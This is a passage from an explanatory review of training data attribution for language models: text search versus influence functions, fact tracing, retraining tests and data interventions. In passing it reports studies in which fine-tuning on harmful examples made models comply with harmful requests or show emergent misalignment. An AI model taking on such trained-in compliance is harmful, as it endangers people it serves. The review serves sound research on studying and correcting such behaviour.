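The second step favours rarity over length. If three words each make up 1% of the corpus, the product of their frequencies is one in a million. For two words that each account for one in 100,000 words, the product is one in ten billion, so the system would choose the shorter phrase.

None of these steps uses the model's parameters, so OLMoTrace would return the same documents if a person had typed the answer. The earlier argument about nearest neighbours therefore applies to OLMoTrace too. The difference is that every document it returns was in the model's training data, so each is a possible cause of the output.

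Liu and colleagues motivate their system by the need to understand why models generate certain responses, and they describe it as a tool for exploring where a model "may have learned" a sequence of words. They also rely on the heuristic that training text which overlaps with an answer is likely to have influenced it. But they are careful to state that users should not interpret the retrieved documents as having caused the answer, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. So by their own account, the system provides neither contributive nor corroborative attribution.

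The system can still help users check a claim. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair. The system found a matching document, which a user could open and follow to the original web page, but the user would have to judge whether to believe it. In another, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits. That is good evidence that the phrase wasn't new, but the model could have picked it up from many other texts.

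*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found a limit of exact matching when it applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. Decisions are presumably very short, which accounts for some of this, but someone who wants to know why the model decided as it did will find few matches.

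The other limit is that small edits break a match. In preliminary tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables and then looked for the original source. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens, but fell behind it by 30 to 45 points out of 100 on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Longer snippets contain more renamed variables, which break the matching text into short fragments that many documents share.

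### Finding the fact and changing the answer

If text search and influence methods picked out the same documents, the distinction between corroborating and contributing would matter little in practice. Researchers have tested whether the two pick out the same documents using fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a language model a particular fact.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first quantitative benchmark for tracing a model's factual knowledge to its training examples. They looked for facts that a model didn't know and trained it further on sentences that stated them, so they knew which sentences had taught it each fact. They gave each method a set of candidates that included the right sentences. BM25, which has no access to the model, found them more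 precisely than methods based on gradients or on the model's internal representations.

Akyürek and colleagues saw two reasons to doubt that this comparison was fair. The model may have partly known some of the facts already, in which case it learned little from the new sentences and a correct influence method should not rank them highly. The questions and the sentences also shared many words, which favors a method that counts words. They therefore made up facts about invented entities, such as "entity-4", which could also appear as "IV-entity". The methods that use the model were much more competitive on this data. Real facts pose another problem, because a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu, and the benchmark would mostly not count that sentence.

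*TRAK* (2023), which introduced a faster gradient-based method, used the same benchmark. But a small set of candidates makes the task much easier. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that TRAK scored 0.401 when given 300 wrong candidates for each fact, but 0.001 when given all 19.6 million sentences. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all facts of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. If that sentence comes first for one fact and fourth for another, the score is 0.625.

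Chang and colleagues also separated two questions that the original benchmark had combined. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and asked it about 5,415 facts. First they measured how well each method found passages that state the fact. Then, for each of the ten passages a method ranked highest, they trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

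Their own method, TrackStar, compares gradients, as TracIn does. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for directions in which gradients are generally large, and scales all gradients to the same length. This last step is equivalent to the second version of relative influence. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a separate model that judges whether two texts have similar meanings:

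| Method | Finding a statement of the fact, Wikipedia | Rise in the right answer's probability, Wikipedia | Finding a statement of the fact, C4 | Rise in the right answer's probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 points | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 points | 0.636 | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 points | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

In both collections, text search is much better at finding text that states the fact, while TrackStar is much better at finding text that changes the answer. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, less than the examples TrackStar retrieved did.

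The results also show how much specificity matters. Without the correction and the scaling, the gradient method scored 0.003 on finding facts in C4 and raised the probability by 0.04 points, mostly because it returned long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Scaling alone increased the score to 0.252 and the probability gain to 1.95 points.

### Why the rankings reverse

Training on a passage that states a fact can teach the model almost nothing if the model already predicts that fact well. With the usual loss, training pushes a word's score up in proportion to how far its probability is below 1. If the model gives "Germany" a probability of 98% after "Munich is a city in", the push is proportional to 0.02. If another passage, which might not mention Munich at all, contains "Germany" where the model gave it 30%, the push is proportional to 0.7, or 35 times as much.

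A passage can also make an answer more likely without stating the fact. The model correctly answered that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The model may have guessed from the first name. If so, a passage that strengthens the link between that name and Ethiopia would help explain the answer. When the question was where the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, the top passage was a listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Across all the facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer's name.

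Some of the passages TrackStar retrieved were errors, though. The top passage for the city where Cadillac originated announced a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages still score too highly because their many small similarities add up.

The two measures also favour different methods by design. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and a passage that states a fact about two named things will usually contain both names. A gradient method estimates how much a small training step on a passage would lower the loss on the query, which is close to what the extra training step measures. However, using gradients isn't enough to explain TrackStar's advantage on that measure, since TRAK also uses them and the passages it retrieved slightly lowered the probability of the right answer.

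More importantly, the extra step shows what a passage would do to the finished model, not what it did during the original training. A passage that taught the model a fact early on might have little effect when the model sees it again. Many of the Wikipedia sentences may never have been in the training data. The results are strong evidence that a passage can support an answer without changing it, but they don't identify the passages that produced the answer.

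Both kinds of information help explain wrong answers. Chang and colleagues searched for passages that had influenced a model's answers to 1,592 questions it was marked wrong on. For 28.5% of the questions, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because the answer was correct. For example, the benchmark listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model had called him an actor. Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

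### Word order and the size of the model

TrackStar built on *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which had shown that influence functions could run on large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. The obstacle was again the size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. For a layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs, the paper's approximation, EK-FAC, replaces a table of a trillion entries with two tables of a million entries each, then corrects the estimate of how strongly the loss curves in each direction.

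They found that the passages that influenced a large model tended to be related to the query in meaning, while those that influenced a small model had more literal overlap with it. Surprisingly, they also found that influence fell almost to zero when a passage had the key phrases in the opposite order from the query. For instance, if a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we would expect a training passage that reads "Paris is the capital of France" to have had very little influence on the answer. BM25 would still rank that passage near the top because it ignores word order, and a reader would accept it as good support for the answer.

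Chang and colleagues found that as models grew and trained for longer, the influential passages more often stated the fact in question. Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes less literal, but a passage can state a fact in quite different words, so both results could mean that larger models depend more on what a passage means. If so, the gap between influence and support should narrow with better models, though it was still wide at 8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues also note that earlier studies, including that of Grosse and colleagues, searched only a small part of the training data, and for fewer than 100 outputs.

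Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested more broadly whether one kind of method can stand in for another. They compared 12 methods across five tasks and seven language models. The methods were based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Methods of different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task but hardly on the model. They suggest that earlier studies found similar performance because the methods often agree about which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. Given the low agreement, a user can't run a text search to save compute and assume that an influence method would have returned the same list. The low agreement doesn't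 show which method is right.

She also can't assume that the influence method is the accurate one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian and to further training that may not have reached a minimum. Most fundamentally, they argue that a change in a language model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. An influence score could therefore correctly estimate how far a passage moved the parameters and still be wrong about whether it changed the answer.

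## Do influence scores predict what happens when the data are changed?

The direct way to check an influence score is to change the training data, retrain the model and look at its output. If a past loan explains Bob's refusal because the model would have estimated his risk differently without it, then a method that gets such differences wrong doesn't explain the refusal, even if the loans it retrieves look relevant.

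### How the test works

An experimenter trains a model and computes a score for every training example. Each score implies a prediction, for instance that Bob's estimated risk would fall by 0.1 points if a certain loan were removed from the training data. She deletes the loan, retrains the model, and compares the actual change with the predicted one. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining.

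When a dataset is large, random variation between training runs can hide the effect of one example. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and sees the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Suppose deleting the loan lowers Bob's estimate from 31% to 30.9%, but estimates from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. To measure the difference with a standard error of 0.05 points, the bank would have to train 200 classifiers with the loan and 200 without it.

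Deleting many examples at once gives a larger effect. The linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK* introduced, uses random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each perhaps half of the whole. The experimenter trains a model on each subset and records its output $f(S_j)$ for one query. She also adds up the influence scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in each subset, which gives a prediction of how the outputs should rank. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the two:

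$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\big[f(S_1), \dots, f(S_m)\big],\; \Big[\sum_{i \in S_1}\tau_i, \dots, \sum_{i \in S_m}\tau_i\Big]\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In the earlier model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence scores are −3, −2, −1 and 6. There are six ways to keep two of the four numbers. The summed scores run from −5 for 1 and 2 to 5 for 3 and 10, and the actual means run from 1.5 to 6.5. Both put the six pairs in the same order, so the linear datamodeling score is a perfect 1. But the influence formula predicts a mean of 2.75 for 1 and 2, when the actual mean is 1.5. A high score therefore shows that a method ranks changes correctly, but the method can still get their size wrong. Size matters to Bob because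 the bank would have approved him only if his estimate had dropped below 23%.

Deletion is also only one way to change the data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, giving it slightly more or less weight, and replacing the whole mixture of data. They warn that an estimate for one of these actions does not justify conclusions about another. The influence formula describes the effect of tiny changes in weight, so even predicting the effect of deletion is an extrapolation.

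### Early doubts

For simple models such as logistic regression, influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining well. Samyadeep Basu, Philip Pope and Soheil Feizi (2021) found that they often fail to do so in deep networks, and called the estimates fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) report in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that Basu's team argued accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of the penalty on large weights during training, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and the query. Because of the dependence on the query, a bank could get accurate scores for one applicant and wrong ones for the next, even with the same classifier.

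*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), by Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard, added that the results are sensitive to the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. The scores may still be right, because runs with different seeds produce models with different training histories, and different examples may have mattered in each. But this sensitivity makes retraining a less reliable test, because a model retrained with a new seed differs from the original in both the seed and the missing example.

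Many researchers turned to indirect tests, such as planting mislabelled examples in the data and counting how many can be found using influence scores. Bae and colleagues object that such tests don't show which step of the calculation went wrong, which makes the method hard to improve. They wanted to know what quantity the formula actually estimates.

### The question that the formula answers

They found five differences between an influence estimate and real retraining. One is that the influence formula describes small movements from the finished model's parameters, while leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch. If the loss has a single minimum, both end in the same place, but a neural network's loss usually has many.

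Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, that both start at 0. One training example requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and another requires $w_1 - w_2 = 2$. Training on both gives $(2, 0)$. If we delete the second example and train from scratch, gradient descent stops at $(1, 1)$, the point nearest the start that satisfies the first example. If we instead continue from $(2, 0)$, the weights don't change, because they already fit the remaining example. For a query whose output is $w_1$, retraining from scratch changes the output from 2 to 1, and continuing leaves it at 2. The influence formula also predicts no change, because the model fits the deleted example perfectly and so that example's gradient is zero.

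Another difference comes from damping, the extra term that makes the approximated loss bowl-shaped. Bae and colleagues point out that damping has the same effect as penalizing any movement away from the finished parameters $\hat\theta$. The formula then approximates the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2$$

where $R$ is the average loss, $z$ the deleted example and $\lambda$ the strength of the damping. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 with $\lambda = 1$, deleting the 10 changes the exact solution from 4 to about 3.14. The damped influence formula gives 3.25, which is close, whereas ordinary retraining gives 2.

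Engineers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If the experimenter resumes training without one example, the model changes partly because it has trained for longer. Bae and colleagues consider this extra change a nuisance and think that influence functions may be more useful than retraining here. The remaining two differences are real errors. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, and the program only approximates the inverse Hessian.

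The paper measured all five sources of mismatch between influence scores and retraining, on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch. The other two sources, which are genuine errors in the approximation, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Influence functions therefore predicted the results of retraining poorly, but they approximated well what the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this function describes how the finished model would change if we removed one example's effect while keeping the model's predictions close to its current ones.

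In Bob's case, leave-one-out retraining shows whether the bank would have refused him if it had never had the loan. The influence formula estimates whether his estimate would change if the bank adjusted its existing classifier to discount the loan and changed little else. Bae and colleagues show that knowing this is still useful, for instance for finding mislabelled examples. But the case for using influential examples as explanations relied on the model's history, and an estimate of how the finished classifier would respond to a small adjustment is only indirect evidence about that history. In the example with two weights, the influence formula misses a training example that determined the answer.

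### Predictions for language models

Grosse and colleagues had made it possible to compute influence for very large language models, but this didn't show whether the estimates were any good. Li and colleagues got their poor results with fine-tuned versions of two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama2 and Mistral. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset.) In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful instructions with compliant answers, mixed with 230 harmless ones. Llama2 then complied with 90% of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on harmless instructions alone, so the 20 examples as a group clearly caused the behaviour.

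Three gradient-based methods nevertheless usually failed to find the harmful examples. The best of the three identified a harmful example as the most influential only 7% of the time for Llama2 and 21% for Mistral. Picking at random would succeed 8% of the time. When Llama2 explained how to commit insider trading, one method's top example was an instruction to suggest ways of recycling paper. Comparing the model's activations for the output with those for each training example succeeded 98% of the time for Llama2 and 96% for Mistral.

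This experiment tested whether a method could find examples that ought to be influential. Li and colleagues didn't delete the top-ranked examples to see what changed. The 20 harmful examples may also have been near substitutes for each other. If so, deleting any one would have made little difference, and a low score for each could be correct. But that would not explain why advice on recycling ranked first.

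The results of Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, are more encouraging. They studied methods that, like TracIn, follow the actual training run. Their standard of truth is also specific to the run. They leave one example out of a single update step, repeat all later steps exactly as before, and measure how the loss on a query differs at the end. The basic formula for predicting this is

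$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(z_q, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}\left(I - \eta_s H_s\right)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size at step $t$, $\theta_T$ the final parameters and $H_s$ the Hessian at step $s$. TracIn has no equivalent of the product in the middle, which tracks how later steps shrink or amplify the effect of an earlier one. In the earlier example of a model that moves halfway towards each number, starting with the 10 moves it by 5. Each of the three later steps halves this, so 0.625 remains at the end.

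The formula assumes plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Most modern models train with AdamW, which also uses running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects:

| Model and training data | Fastest training, plain formula | Fastest training, AdamW formula | Slowest training, plain formula | Slowest training, AdamW formula |
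|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

"Fastest" and "slowest" refer to the largest and smallest step sizes tested. The correction helped in every case, so part of the earlier failure came from using a formula for the wrong training procedure. In most settings, step size mattered at least as much as the correction. Each step adds a small error, which is larger for larger steps, and the errors accumulate until training ends. A bank that fine-tunes an existing model with small steps could expect much better predictions than one that trains a model from scratch with large steps. Deng and colleagues also estimate the error for each example without retraining.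 Their estimates correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so a user could at least tell which scores to distrust.

These correlations are not evidence about what would have happened if the example had been removed from training entirely. Training often passes through the data several times, so an example left out of one step still affects the model through the other steps that use it.

Disagreement between methods is another reason for caution. Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Their predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when the two methods were of the same kind. Across different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only for pairings of a method that counts shared words with one that uses a separate text-embedding model. Their test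 also fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so the scores of two methods with exactly opposite rankings would predict each other perfectly. They did not retrain any models to check the rankings.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Using 300 sample queries, they scored each fine-tuning example by how much increasing its weight should encourage abstention. One example scored as encouraging abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the recorded answer explained that she is fictional.

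They then took 2.5% of the examples from each end of the ranking and retrained the models with these examples deleted or given double weight. They kept the order of the data fixed and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison. If the scores were right, doubling the helpful examples or deleting the harmful ones should have made the models abstain more, and the opposite changes should have made them abstain less. The effects were unstable and sometimes in the wrong direction, and the results were no better than the unmodified model's. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

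The same examples had large effects when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the answers. The models abstained more when the new answers were abstentions and less when they were attempts to answer. Both effects were considerably larger than those of rewriting random examples.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results. The table shows the safety score of one model, OLMo2-7B, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A higher score is safer, and the score before any change was 0.841.

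| Change to the selected examples | Supposedly helpful | Supposedly harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the helpful examples made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the harmful ones made it slightly safer. Deleting either group gave the same score. Differences of two or three points may be noise, since deleting random examples moved the score by 3.5 points, but the predicted opposite effects did not appear.

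Selection by influence clearly mattered when the new answers complied with the requests, at least on HarmBench. On another collection of harmful requests, rewriting the helpful examples to comply lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346, so the choice of examples made almost no difference there. Rewriting the helpful examples to refuse raised that score to 0.880, but the model also began to refuse many harmless requests, and its score on a test of that problem fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

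Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting answers doesn't test the influence formula, since a new answer has a different gradient from the old one. Their results suggest that influence scores can locate training questions on which a behaviour depends, even when the scores mispredict the effect of the original answers. That is valuable to someone who wants to change a model. It doesn't help much with Bob's question, because his refusal came from the loans as the bank recorded them, and the experiment gives little reason to trust scores for examples in their original form.

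### Influence on a component or a concept

Deletion has worked better in small models when the target was one component rather than a general behaviour. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Bob Smith" and later "Bob" again, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely. They restricted the influence formula to the parameters of one such component and replaced the loss on a query with a measure of how well the component performs this function.

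They retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and intervened during the period when induction heads normally appear. Blocking the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads appear sooner. Doing the same to random samples had almost no effect. The influential samples often contained highly repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX or a meaningless string of letters repeated over and over. The models' ability to use a long text to predict its later words also rose and fell with the strength of the heads.

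The influence scores passed this test, because removing the samples they identified had the predicted effect. But the effect was on when the induction heads formed. Whether Chen and colleagues deleted or repeated the samples, the heads eventually became about as strong as in the original models. Their strength still increased noticeably when a random 95% of the samples in the period were kept from affecting training. Chen and colleagues describe the influential samples as necessary, but they seem necessary only for the heads to form on schedule. They also conclude that the final result depends on the training data collectively. So a list of influential samples could explain why a model had an induction head at a certain step, but not why the finished model has one.

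They also asked a language model to describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs that generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text increased the measured strength of induction heads by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest model raised this measure from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns from the largest model itself raised it only to 0.521. The scores here seem to reflect a general property of repetitive text more than anything specific to one model.

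Kowal and colleagues compute influence on a concept instead of a query, and they also retrained their models. They used four small datasets, each with half its examples bad, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. Fine-tuning on such narrow material can make a language model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Another language model rated how "evil" the models' answers were from 0 to 100.

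Deleting the highest-scoring examples made the models substantially less evil, and training only on the top 10% to 20% often made them more evil than training on all the data. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 after training on the full dataset and at least ten times higher after training on only the selected examples. Scores for the concept did better than ordinary influence functions in all these tests, although the paper's abstract calls the two comparable.

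The next experiment used real conversations between people and assistants. Before fine-tuning, the model had an evil rating of about 0.5 and scored 38 for following instructions. Fine-tuning on all the data raised these to 2.3 and 67. Fine-tuning on the 5% of the data that looked safest gave the best result, with the same 67 and an evil rating of 0.8. The simplest method selected this 5%. It just measures how strongly an example's activations point in the direction of the concept, and does not estimate how training on the example would change the model. It also took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

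A successful deletion is therefore weak evidence that the influence estimates are accurate. If half of a dataset is harmful, any method that recognizes harmful text can improve the model by removing it. But activation-based methods failed in some of the artificial tests, where the bad examples were mistakes in school maths problems and looked nothing like evil conversation. The gradient-based methods did find something there that comparing texts for similarity would miss.

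### Tracing toxic language

The unit of text also matters. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to find the training text that teaches a language model to be toxic. They trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They used a separate classifier to pick toxic sentences from a benchmark, then computed each training document's average contribution to the model's probability of writing those sentences. They then deleted the most influential documents and retrained the model from scratch.

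Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction and 13% less accurate on another language task.

Coalson and colleagues concluded that whole documents were too coarse. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens, of which 5 are toxic and score 10 each, while the others score 0.1. Its total is 149.5. A harmless document with 2,000 tokens that each score 0.1 has a total of 200, so it ranks higher and the bank of documents to delete fills up with harmless text. They therefore scored each token $x_{ij}$ separately, where $j$ is its position in document $i$, and subtracted the influence on non-toxic sentences:

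$$S_{ij} = \left(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}}\right)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_{ij}, \theta)$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and non-toxic sentences. The subtraction removes the effect of words such as "the", which help the model write any sentence. Starting from the tokens in the top 1%, they prioritized documents where high-scoring tokens were frequent and included the tokens next to the high-scoring ones, up to 2% of the whole text.

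They did not delete these tokens. During training, they penalized the model for giving them a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log p(x_{ij}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log p(x_{ij})$$

where $T_i$ contains the selected positions in document $i$ and $p(x_{ij})$ is the probability of a token given the text before it. Ordinary training makes the probability of each token in the text higher, and deletion merely stops this, but the penalty actively makes the probability lower. Matlin and colleagues summarize the result as a reduction in toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, in models with up to a billion parameters, with fluency still at an acceptable level.

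Coalson and colleagues changed both the unit and the action, penalizing tokens instead of deleting documents, so their comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the finer scores. They justify the penalty by saying that removal had proved insufficient, but the experiment they cite removed documents, not tokens. The penalty would presumably also reduce toxicity if a list of offensive words had selected the tokens, although the paper does report better results than existing filters, including one based on a dictionary. The classifier that rated the models' toxicity had also picked the toxic sentences, so the measured reduction may partly reflect what that classifier labels as toxic.

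The scores from the small model also worked for larger ones. Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours with the small model and would have taken 145 hours with a billion-parameter model and no shortcuts. Models that learn from the same text may well become toxic for the same reasons, so the scores could be accurate for each of them. But if one list of tokens works for several models, a user learns more from it about the text than about any particular model.

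### Five questions about the same data

Matlin and colleagues separate five questions that studies like these tend to run together. Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiments, but it is specific about the evidence that each question needs and what that evidence leaves unproved:

| Question | Relevant evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed to the behaviour? | Influence estimates for a stated target and a stated change to the data | That the same data will be useful in later training |
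| What property of the data might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the content, wording and structure, with rival explanations | That the model really depends on the property a person noticed |
| Does the relationship predict new cases? | Predictions checked on evidence that played no part in making them | That a correct forecast of influence scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
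| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and measures side effects as well | That the reason for trying the change was right, or that it will work elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that connects data, internal representations and behaviour | That this account identifies the best data for future training |

The questions don't have to be answered in order. A bank could improve its classifier by deleting a group of loans from its training data without knowing why that worked. It could also understand the history of its present classifier in detail and still not know which loans to train on next year.

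In the work on toxicity, the failed deletion of documents belongs under the table's first question because it showed that documents were too large a unit. The scores for dense groups of tokens suggested a property that might explain the toxicity. The results of the penalty during training are evidence that an intervention helped, and tests of the models' layers give limited support to an account of the computation. Coalson and colleagues report that these layers contained no activation direction representing toxicity, unlike the layers of models that had learned to reject toxic content after training.

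The tests on larger models reused the same tokens from the same web text. Matlin and colleagues therefore point out that nobody yet knows whether the property would help to select data from a different collection, or whether it would beat a toxicity classifier that takes little compute, once the compute used to calculate influence is counted. They apply the same standard to their own proposal that attribution should guide the choice of training data. They write that the proposal fails if rules derived from attribution do no better on new text than simpler selection methods that use the same total compute.
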